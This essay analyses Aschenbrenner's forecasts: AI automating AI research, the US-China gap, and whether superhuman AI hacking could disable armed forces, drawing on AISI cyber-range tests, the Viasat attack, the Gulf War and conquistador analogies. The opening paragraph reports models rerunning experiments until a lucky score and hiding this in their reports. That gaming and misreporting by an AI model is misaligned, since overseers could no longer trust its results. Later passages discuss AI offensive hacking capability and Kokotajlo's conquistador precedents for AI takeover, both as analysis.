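In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of Epoch AI tested models on a whole research project. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, using 3,000 GPU-hours each, and compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 failed to improve on the starting point. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better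 score by chance, and they hid or played down the repetition in their reports. Newer models that had already seen the published method did better but still could not fully reproduce its results.

Misleading reports of this kind are a particular problem for an intelligence explosion. If people have to check every result, checking limits the pace of research, and a laboratory can't safely let millions of researchers build on one another's findings. The test covered only one invention, though, and recent models reportedly scored far better than models from a year earlier would have. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, but notes that agents do well when success is easy to verify. Such tests also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)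 warns that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

At the doubled pace that METR estimates, a three-month lead equals about six months of progress at the earlier pace. That lead is useful to a company selling AI models, but it is far smaller than the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. The premise still depends on a tenfold speed-up that nobody had observed by the end of 2026.

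### How far China is behind

In 2024 Aschenbrenner put the best Chinese models on a level with the second tier of American laboratories. His example was Yi-Large, which reached roughly GPT-4's level more than a year after GPT-4 came out. The gap between released models has since narrowed. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October Epoch AI had put the gap for open-weight models at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more for the hacking claim. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run it.)

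These estimates leave out models that laboratories have not released. METR's reviewers saw data on several such models at Anthropic, and Chinese companies may hold some back too. A military would use the best system it could get, released or not, so the gap that matters is between the strongest internal models. If American companies keep new models to themselves for longer than Chinese companies do, comparing public models understates the American lead. An unreleased Chinese model could also make the lead smaller than it looks.

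The United States has a clearer lead in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites does not show how the countries compare overall, but Epoch also found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

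Aschenbrenner expected chips to hold China back less than this. He thought its factories could make large numbers of adequate chips within a few years, at perhaps two to three times Nvidia's cost for the same performance. Electricity would then be the main limit, and China had built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits him with recognising the importance of electricity before most of the industry did. But China is short of chips, despite having plenty of electricity.

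### Whether a rival a few months behind would catch up

Aschenbrenner thinks a state that is months behind on AGI might never recover, and writes of a "limited window" before the leading state has "irreversibly pulled away". Simple arithmetic suggests that the lead would grow only temporarily if both states follow the same path. Suppose the leader improves its algorithms by 5 OOMs between January and December and then returns to the old pace, while its rival does the same three months later. The leader is 1.25 OOMs ahead from April until the end of the year. By the following April, the gap has shrunk to its original 0.125 OOMs.

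The gap closes because progress slows, which Aschenbrenner accepts must happen eventually. If algorithms improved by 25 orders of magnitude, GPT-4 could be trained with a handful of arithmetic operations. If the slowdown came only after many orders of magnitude of progress, the leader would stay well ahead for longer, and might use that time to build weapons or missile defences that its rival could not overcome, or to sabotage the rival's AI project. In either case, the lasting advantage would come from what the leader did with its lead rather than from arriving first.

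Computing power gives a better reason to expect states to diverge. With a tenth of the chips, China could run only a tenth as many automated researchers and experiments, so it would progress more slowly. If it started three months late and improved its algorithms half as fast as the United States, it would need two years to gain the five orders of magnitude that the Americans gained in one, and would finish 15 months behind them. On this view, a lead of months matters when the leader also has far more chips, while two states with equal data centres would stay close together.

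Theft would reduce the leader's advantage, and Aschenbrenner distinguishes two kinds. If a spy copied the weights of an automated researcher, China would have the finished system and could begin its own intelligence explosion at once. Stealing the leader's training methods would save China years of research, but it would still have to train a model itself. He thinks someone could explain the main ideas in an hour-long call.

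Some people doubt that stolen methods would be enough, because large training runs also depend on practical skill that nobody writes down. Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese engineers already have this skill from training large models of their own. Their models were three months behind the public frontier in 2026, which supports him on that point.

A state could not easily put off security until it had a lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that security "can't be bolted on later", since the necessary infrastructure takes years to build and engineers can't redesign chips overnight. A laboratory that started guarding against spies only when it built superintelligence would still be poorly protected when a three-month lead ended.

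If China stole the weights, it would still have fewer chips to run them on, so it would run fewer copies than the laboratory it stole from and improve them more slowly. This would help the United States only if it kept developing its own system. Aschenbrenner worries that while the Americans paused to make theirs safe, a less cautious China could take the stolen system through the intelligence explosion and reach superintelligence first.

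## Whether hacking could disable an armed force

Even if a lead of a few months did open a large gap in capability, the leading state would need two things to win by hacking: AI that finds software flaws better than any human, and a way to use those flaws to stop an army, navy and air force from fighting. By December 2026 AI had come a long way towards finding flaws that well, but much of the problem of stopping armed forces from fighting has little to do with code.

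### What an attacker needs besides software flaws

A software flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend. AI is well suited to looking for such mistakes because it can often get a copy of the program, try millions of inputs and see at once whether one works. A failed attempt uses only computing time.

Attacking a working military leaves much less room for error. An air-defence unit, for example, might have a radar, a computer that tracks aircraft, a missile launcher and a radio link to headquarters. An attacker who knows of a flaw in the tracking computer still has to get malicious code onto it. If the computer is air-gapped, a person may have to carry the code in, for instance during a supplier's delivery. A superintelligence might be very good at persuading people to help, but it could not make the next delivery arrive sooner, and a state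 with a short lead could wait only weeks.

The attacker also has to know the equipment. Unlike Windows, the software that aims a Chinese destroyer's missiles can't be bought and studied, and two destroyers of the same class may run different versions. The attacker would have to steal the code or get into the network and work out how the system behaves. A state with good intelligence agencies would already have some of this information, and AI could make sense of stolen manuals and code much faster than human analysts.

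The attack also has to hit many systems within a few hours, because once the first radars fail, commanders elsewhere will disconnect equipment and put their forces on alert. The attacker can't rehearse on the real targets without risking discovery. Small failure rates compound across many targets. If the plan requires disabling ten systems together, and each attempt independently works 90% of the time, the whole plan works only 35% of the time. With 20 systems, it works 12% of the time. If each attempt works 99% of the time, the chances rise to 90% and 82%. A plan that can tolerate a few failed attempts has better odds, but the surviving systems may still be able to shoot.

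After the attack, technicians will restart machines, reinstall software from clean copies and replace broken parts. The attacker must either cause damage that takes a long time to repair or keep breaking in after the defenders know what is happening.

To win the war, the attacker must also bomb the paralysed army's bases, occupy its territory or persuade its government to surrender before the army recovers. Assembling troops and ships takes weeks and is visible to satellites, so it may alert the target before the hack. The attacker could instead launch the hack without assembling forces and demand surrender, but a government that expects its technicians to fix the damage in a week has a reason to hold out.

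Even a willing military may be slow to use a new weapon. For *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), four OpenAI staff members interviewed senior figures in American defence. One interviewee, the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, said that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they assimilate it. He compared an unready military to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. A commander given a superhuman hacking system would have to plan a war around it with no experience of how often it fails.

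### The British tests of AI hackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well AI models can break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported on The Last Ones, a range that imitates the network of a small company with weak security. The designers left a 32-step route for an attacker to find, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

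Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

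AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections for the range, including signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrators, and software that guards individual machines. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

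AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which AI models had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section of a network. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and AISI gave them no guidance beyond the goal. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

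| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful models | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra |
| Security | Weak | Hardened |
| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Automatic defences | None | Protective software on machines |
| Defenders who respond | None | None |
| Full solutions | 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs |

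The run counts for Zero Energy come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, said the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

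The two ranges and the models tested on them differ, so the results don't measure a single trend. Still, in eight months the best published result went from occasional success against a weak network with a planted route to consistent success against a hardened network with no planted route. Because the Astra models are not superintelligences, this is strong evidence for the premise that early superintelligence would be far better at hacking than any human.

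AISI described several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. It had disabled the models' own safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Protective software ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to what it detected. This is a large omission because the median run lasted more than 15 hours. A team that noticed the intruder in the fifth hour could have cut off the machines it was using. Nobody knows how often the models would have gone unnoticed or found another way in.

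A configuration mistake in the range's router also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. This may make little difference for a company, because criminals often get that far with a stolen password. It matters more for an armed force, because getting in from outside is the hardest part of attacking an isolated network, and the models could skip part of that stage.

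Two smaller problems also helped the models. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for login credentials, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The machines lacked the latest security updates, since their software dated from before September 2026. But Zorz notes that AISI thinks the models could do better with better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human partner.

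Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove near-perfect reliability. A model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. An 80% success rate would be very good for espionage, but an attack that required breaching ten such networks at once would work only about 11% of the time. A military planner would therefore need many more runs before relying on the model in a war.

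Results on real products are less one-sided. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra tasks that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy tasks, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any task in the top category, Elite. Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, which suggests that human ratings are a poor guide to what an AI will find difficult, so it is hard to predict how such a model would do against a missile battery.

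OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Both criteria concern breaking into systems and carrying out attacks, so a model could meet either one without being able to keep a thousand military systems out of action for a week.

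### What a company network can show about a military

Armed forces have many networks like those of a company, where they pay staff, order spare parts, book transport and send email on commercial software, often on Windows. An intruder with administrative control of such a network can usually shut down or erase its machines, so an AI would need to do little more than the Astra models did to cause serious damage. The results are good evidence that AI could disrupt a military's administration and logistics.

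Some real networks are probably easier to enter than Zero Energy, which has no staff to trick and no forgotten old machines. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. Criminals have had similar success. In November the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September but exploited no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

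Weapons are less like an office. A warship's radar or a missile launcher may use specialised computers and intermittent radio links, and its crew will notice when it stops working. Taking over the email system at headquarters would not give an attacker control of the radar or the launcher. Zero Energy contains no systems like these.

AISI's Cooling Tower range comes closer, because it includes operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck on the office computers before it could properly attempt the machinery. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts the next month. AI can therefore cross from office computers to industrial equipment, at least in a simulation without defenders. Military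 equipment may be harder to learn about, but reaching it involves the same basic step.

The published tests do not cover what happens after a break-in. In Zero Energy, the run ended once a model had the research administrator's credentials. Nobody measured whether hundreds of copies could enter different networks, wait unnoticed, strike in the same hour and keep the networks down while technicians tried to restore them. An armed force could run such an exercise on its own equipment, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

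### Why hacking might be enough

An attacker might be able to stop an army by hacking its supply system, without touching its best-protected weapons. Fuel for tanks and spare parts for aircraft move through railways, ports, warehouses and civilian contractors. These operators use ordinary commercial software and are connected to the outside world because they have to take orders and track deliveries. If fuel stopped arriving, an armoured division could be stuck within days.

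AI could also attack far more targets than human hackers can. Skilled hackers are scarce, so an intelligence agency has to choose which networks to attack. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, breaking into 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million in model usage, less than the price of many single missiles. With enough chips, copies of the model could break into all of them in a few days. Real military networks would cost more to break into, perhaps a hundred times more, but $170 million is still a small sum in a war between great powers.

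The copies could also learn from one another. In the superintelligence chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to learn from every other copy's experience and share what they are working on. He is describing AI research, but the same ability would help hackers. If one copy learned how a rival's supply depots set up their computers, every copy attacking a depot could use that information at once.

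Many systems also share the same flaws, because they share operating systems, chips and network equipment. In OpenAI's tests, Astra escaped from the protected area in which a browser runs web pages, and separately combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system, SecurityWeek reports. A flaw in a widely used operating system may expose every machine that runs it, including a general's laptop or a server in a port. Shared flaws can also make a simultaneous attack more likely to succeed against every target. If ten independent attempts each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%. If all ten depend on one flaw, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and that chance could be close to 90%.

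The best argument for the hacking claim may be that a state can win a conventional war without disabling all of its enemy's forces. Suppose a country has 40 air-defence batteries and an attacker blinds ten of them for six hours. Aircraft could fly through the gap and destroy those ten, along with nearby runways and command posts, before technicians restored the software. A temporary fault would then have led to permanent losses.

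Commanders might also stop trusting systems that still worked. If some screens had shown false information, officers would have to check the rest by telephone or by sending someone to look, which takes time they may not have.

All of this supports Aschenbrenner's forecast that hacking could "cripple much of" a force more than it supports his suggestion that hacking could shut down whole militaries. It also depends on the leader having aircraft and troops within reach. The United States might have them for a war over Taiwan, but to defeat China itself it would need a far larger force than it could assemble in a few weeks.

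### Why an army might keep fighting

Armed forces keep some systems off outside networks, and they could disconnect more if they expected an attack. Global Security Review's *The AI Revolution’s Outsized Impact on Deterrence* urges the United States to physically isolate its command systems in case another country launches a superintelligent cyberattack. However, a radar that no longer shares its picture with other units is safer from hackers but less useful in a battle. The threat of hacking could therefore weaken a military without any attack, if it led the military to disconnect half its equipment.

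Old equipment offers some protection. Large militaries use several generations of vehicles, radios and radars at once, made by different companies, so a flaw in one model often won't exist in another. However, old computers that remain on a network are usually easier to attack than new ones, because their makers may have stopped fixing them. Age is an advantage only when outsiders have no way to reach a machine or when it has no computer worth attacking, such as a field gun with an optical sight.

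Soldiers can also do by hand much of what computers do for them. They can read paper maps, aim with optical sights, send messengers and follow orders they received before the attack. They would be slower and less accurate, and units that had never practised these methods would do badly, but the army could still fight. To shut down a military in the ordinary sense, hackers would have to stop the infantry as well as the radars, which would require other weapons or the government's surrender.

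Manual methods are a poor substitute for computers in some parts of a modern force. Crews cannot intercept a fast missile by eye, and a modern fighter aircraft cannot fly without its computers. A country that relied on air defenses and fighters could lose control of the air if hackers disabled them, even if most of its soldiers were unharmed and ready to fight.

The attacker's tools also become less effective once used. Defenders can examine the malicious code, find the flaw it exploits and tell others how to fix it. Human hackers have often spent months preparing access that was useless a week after they used it. A superintelligence could find new flaws much faster, so the outcome would depend on whether it could break systems faster than defenders could repair them. Network owners would also be watching for further attacks by then, and could disconnect their systems.

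### Defenders with AI and the word "undefended"

A rival a few months behind would have its own AI to help with defence. It would also have its systems' source code, permission to inspect everything, and physical control of the machines. An attacker has to work out much of how those systems operate from outside.

By 2026, the same skill that helps attackers break in had also proved useful to defenders. In one defensive trial by AISI, a model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. It cost less than £150, and engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. The British government also held weekly sessions in which staff used the latest models to scan its public code for flaws. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, June 2026), an account of this work, warns that a model that scores high in artificial tests will not necessarily be good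 at finding and fixing flaws in real systems.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, thought that by autumn AI was allowing engineers to find and fix software flaws faster than ever. He said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used worldwide, had received more than a thousand security fixes in a single month. But he also warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Security fixes protect only the machines on which someone installs them.

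Installing fixes is slower than finding flaws, especially in a military. If an AI makes a mistake while rewriting a ship's software, the navy may lose the use of the ship, so it will want to test any change first and may have to wait until the ship is in port. An attacker who crashes the target by mistake loses little. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. He expected AI-assisted attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up.

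These delays would matter most if the lead were short. Suppose the rival's AI finds 95% of the serious flaws in its military software within a month, but engineers can install only a third of the fixes before the attack. About two-thirds of the flaws would still be open, even though the defenders knew about nearly all of them. A government could prepare by fixing its systems years earlier, as weaker AI made this possible, and by practising quick updates, so much depends on what the rival did before it fell behind.

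A much smarter attacker might still find flaws that the defenders' AI missed. Engineers can reduce this risk for small programs by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification, and AI is making such proofs easier to produce. A proof would not help against faulty hardware, a mistake in the specification or an officer who gave away a password. So there is no good reason to assume that every computer can be hacked, or that any large organisation could secure all of its computers in time.

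Situational Awareness claims that superintelligence could hack any "undefended" system, which leaves open whether it could beat a capable defence. If "undefended" means only that nobody is actively defending the system, the claim has nearly come true, because in 2026 AI well short of superintelligence took over a network that had strong protections but no active defenders. The word could also cover a Chinese military with thousands of engineers and slightly older AI, but no published test has put an AI attacker against a defence like that.

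### The Viasat attack in Ukraine

The best wartime evidence comes from an attack by human hackers. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. American and European officials said the aim was to make it harder for Ukraine's government and military to communicate, according to The Record.

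The hackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the network that Viasat used to manage customers' modems. They then sent the modems legitimate management commands that overwrote part of their memory, according to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack*. A single point of control thus exposed many machines, as the argument from shared flaws would predict. CyberScoop reported that Thomas Rid, who studies cyber conflict, found the attack less sophisticated than he had expected and thought it had needed less preparation than people assumed.

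Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Most users kept their service. The damage was confined to one consumer part of the network, and Viasat said that the government users it managed directly were unaffected. Yet contracts seen by Reuters show that KA-SAT also served Ukrainian military and police units, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). Both accounts could be true if those units bought their service through the consumer side.

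Repairs took weeks. Restarting the modems did not fix them, and although a factory update could, Viasat found it faster to send out new ones. It had shipped nearly 30,000 to distributors when it published its account on 30 March, almost five weeks after the attack. In Germany, the operator Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines for several weeks, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. The hackers also kept trying to deny service to users for many weeks while Viasat's staff responded, according to the company's summary of a later DEF CON talk, *Defending KA-SAT*. How long each Ukrainian unit went without its connection is not public.

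The Ukrainian official Victor Zhora caused much of the confusion about the military effect of the Viasat hack. In March 2022 he spoke of a "huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war", and many reports took this to mean the army had been badly hit. In September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that he had meant the loss of a backup and that the main services had kept working (Zero Day, *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*). Zhora had reasons to play down the damage during a war, but EuRepoC (2023), a research project that tracks cyber incidents, also concluded that the effect on military and police communications was limited.

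The attackers had several things a larger operation would need. They reached the target, hit thousands of machines at once, caused damage that lasted for weeks, and had an invading army ready to take advantage. Russia still failed to capture Kyiv. The Carnegie Endowment judges that ordinary radio jamming gave Russian forces a tactical edge in the battle for the city. It says the loss of the modems plausibly worsened Ukrainian communications at the front, but this is unconfirmed.

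A superintelligence could have attacked the mobile networks and the army's other communications on the same morning, so the failure in 2022 doesn't show that such an attack would fail. It does show how useful a single backup can be, because an attacker must disable every important channel to cut a unit off. If a brigade can use satellite internet, mobile phones, a wired line and field radios, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of disabling each, the brigade still has about a one-in-three chance of keeping at least one.

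Russia also could not keep up its early pace. It began the war with a wave of attacks that erased data but reportedly caused little practical disruption to the organisations they hit. Within several weeks its destructive cyberattacks had become fewer, weaker and less inventive, according to the Carnegie Endowment. AI that found new flaws every day might have sustained the campaign for longer, if it could still reach networks whose owners now expected attacks.

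## The Gulf War and the conquistadors as evidence

Aschenbrenner's historical evidence comes from wars in which one side had better weapons. His main case is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. He adds Iran's missile attack on Israel in 2024, the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s, and a thought experiment about the 20th century. Nobody won any of these wars by hacking, so they are only indirect evidence for the hacking claim, in that they suggest how valuable a technological lead can be.

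### The coalition's victory over Iraq

Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. According to Situational Awareness, the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, although an attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers to dislodge an entrenched army. Yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, which he calls decisive but not "godlike". It included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked through darkness and dust.

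The odds were better for the coalition than this account suggests. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) concluded from later histories of the war that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the region. The 100-hour ground war also followed six weeks of bombing, which destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks there. But some of the most one-sided battles were between forces of roughly equal size. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade destroyed an Iraqi brigade of similar size in 40 minutes without losing a soldier.

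The Gulf War is good evidence that a large, experienced army can lose almost everything to an opponent with better but quite ordinary technology. However, the coalition's advantage came from weapons it had already built, issued to its troops and practised with. The coalition also took more than five months to assemble its forces after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, which is longer than a three-month lead. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could attack without risking a nuclear strike on its own cities.

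### Iraq's army after it lost its command network

The bombing of Iraqi headquarters, communications and air defences was the closest thing in the Gulf War to a mass hack. According to Military Strategy Magazine, believers in a "revolution in military affairs" saw the war as proof because precision weapons had disabled Iraq's command and control. In 1993 two analysts, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, wrote that "cyber war is coming". The idea of beating an army through its information systems is therefore much older than the idea of using superintelligence to do it.

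The bombing quickly crippled Iraq's air defences, and the coalition then flew over the country almost unopposed. This fits Aschenbrenner's forecast that hacking could "cripple much of" a rival's force. But the army kept operating. A month after the coalition destroyed key parts of the command network, the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, moved several divisions into new positions to protect the army's retreat. Biddle estimates that 600 to 2,000 Iraqi tanks then fought back. One Guard division counterattacked at night after losing its positions. The coalition had to destroy these units with tanks and aircraft.

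A superintelligence might damage an army's communications more than the 1991 bombing damaged Iraq's, and a modern army relies on computers far more than Iraq's did. But in the example Aschenbrenner relies on most, an army that had lost much of its command network kept fighting, though badly.

### Why the coalition lost so few soldiers

Military analysts disagree about how much technology contributed to the result. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) describes one camp that credits stealth aircraft, guided missiles and electronics, and another that credits the coalition troops' better training and dedication. Rochlin and Demchak report that after the first few days the fighting looked more like a structured training exercise than a contest, which is another reason for caution.

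The coalition lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops in the Gulf War, and Biddle thinks neither technology nor skill explains this by itself. The US Marines fought mainly in tanks from the 1960s, yet they lost fewer of them than the US Army lost of its modern M1A1s. In mock battles in the Mojave Desert, army units with M1A1s also usually lost to a highly skilled opponent with simulated Iraqi-type tanks. Israel had a similar advantage in skill over its enemies when it won in 1967, but its loss rate was more than ten times as high as the coalition's.

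Biddle argues that advanced weapons made ordinary mistakes far more damaging. Iraqi Republican Guard crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand could not stop a modern shell, and in a flat desert it showed American gunners where to aim. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. Some crews thought the first explosions were an air raid and left their tanks to take shelter.

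Biddle tested this explanation with a computer reconstruction of the battle of 73 Easting, where an American force with 68 armoured vehicles destroyed an Iraqi brigade. Analysts reran the battle with different equipment and different mistakes.

| Simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened, with both Iraqi mistakes | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
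| Iraqis get a warning but do not dig in properly | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | Almost 50 |
| Both mistakes, but Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Both mistakes, but Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Both mistakes, but the American formation is strung out | More than 25 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost over 70% of their vehicles despite having all their technology, but when the Iraqis made either one, the Americans won with almost as few losses as in the real battle. But the simulation covers a single battle and assumes that Iraqi troops were otherwise as good as American ones, which they were not. The large differences between the rows are more informative than the exact numbers.

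Biddle (1997) replied to several critics of this explanation in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Thomas Keaney put more weight on air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought the coalition won because it had a better picture of the battlefield. Daryl Press argued that the coalition's technology and its skill were each enough to win. His evidence for technology was a battle at Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired at M1A1s from close range and, he said, could not pierce their armour. Biddle answered that the Iraqis did destroy four M1A1s there, and that at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits in total. The battle is therefore weak evidence of how the M1A1 would do against competent gunners.

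Biddle also accused Press of answering the easier question of why the coalition won so clearly, rather than why it lost so few soldiers. But the easier question may be the right one for Aschenbrenner's argument. Even with ten times the losses, about 2,400 soldiers, the coalition would still have had a decisive advantage. If Press is right that technology was enough for a clear win, the Gulf War supports Aschenbrenner fairly well.

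Biddle's view is harder to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's use of the war. He suspects the result would have been similar if Iraq's troops had had American equipment but used it as badly as their own. If so, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years was not necessary for the victory. The same lead might have been much less valuable against a more skilled army. China has studied the war, but The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that its military, like many American analysts, paid too little attention to skill.

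Yet Biddle's theory also suggests a better argument for the hacking claim than any that Aschenbrenner gives. Software flaws are mistakes, and superhuman hackers would be extremely good at exploiting them. If correcting one of two mistakes barely helped the simulated Iraqis, a military that fixed half its software flaws might be almost as exposed as before. The argument is weaker for a whole armed force than for a single network, because each unit makes different mistakes. Also, the Iraqis' mistakes were fatal only because American tanks were close enough to shoot at them.

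### Iran's attack on Israel

Aschenbrenner's more recent example is Iran's attack on Israel in 2024. He writes that Iran launched 300 missiles and that Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted "99%" of them. He uses the attack to suggest that better sensors and targeting could greatly improve missile defence.

The example supports the idea that a technologically superior defender can defeat a large attack. It has little to do with hacking, since the defenders shot the missiles down with interceptors they had spent years developing and building. It also shows how demanding the standard becomes against nuclear weapons. If a defender had an independent 99% chance of stopping each of 300 missiles, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only about 5%. To have an even chance of stopping them all, the defender would need about a 99.8% chance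 of stopping each one.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Situational Awareness discusses the conquests in its passage about a coup in the United States, not in its chapter on war. Aschenbrenner writes that Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards, Francisco Pizarro the Inca empire with about 300, and "Alfonso" (Afonso de Albuquerque) the Indian Ocean with about 1,000 Portuguese. He attributes their success to better technology and "strategic and diplomatic cunning".

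Aschenbrenner probably took the examples, directly or indirectly, from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Kokotajlo discusses the same three men in the same order, says that they lacked "god-like" technology, and uses the same phrase about cunning. The choice of Afonso is especially strong evidence, because Kokotajlo had not heard of him until the day he wrote the post, when he looked for a third case to add to the two famous ones.

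Kokotajlo argues against the view that an AI starting out in one laboratory could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. He thinks the conquests show that a small force can sometimes take over a large region with only moderately better technology and strategy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home, so he concludes that the Spaniards must have had some other advantage. He guesses that they had more experience of dealing with unfamiliar peoples. He cautions that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

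Counting only the Europeans leaves out most of the people who fought on their side. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk with a written discussion, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a "diplomatic process" in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. Commenters added that the peoples of the region were often enemies of one another, and that the Spaniards at first ruled through local elites and existing tribute systems.

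Disease also helped the Spaniards. Matthew Barnett replied to Kokotajlo that smallpox, to which Native Americans had no immunity, mattered far more than weapons or strategy. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso, and that an empire that had lost 90% of its people would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett thought that a society with such losses would hardly function, so counting the survivors would overstate its strength. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books.

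The timing of the epidemics partly supports each side. Cortés had already taken the Aztec emperor hostage and found allies before smallpox spread through the region, but Pizarro arrived when the Inca empire had both a plague and a civil war. Afonso is the clearest case, since his enemies were healthy and sometimes had more cannons than he did. But he wanted to control ports, which was a much smaller task than conquering an empire, and the Portuguese had excellent ships for that task.

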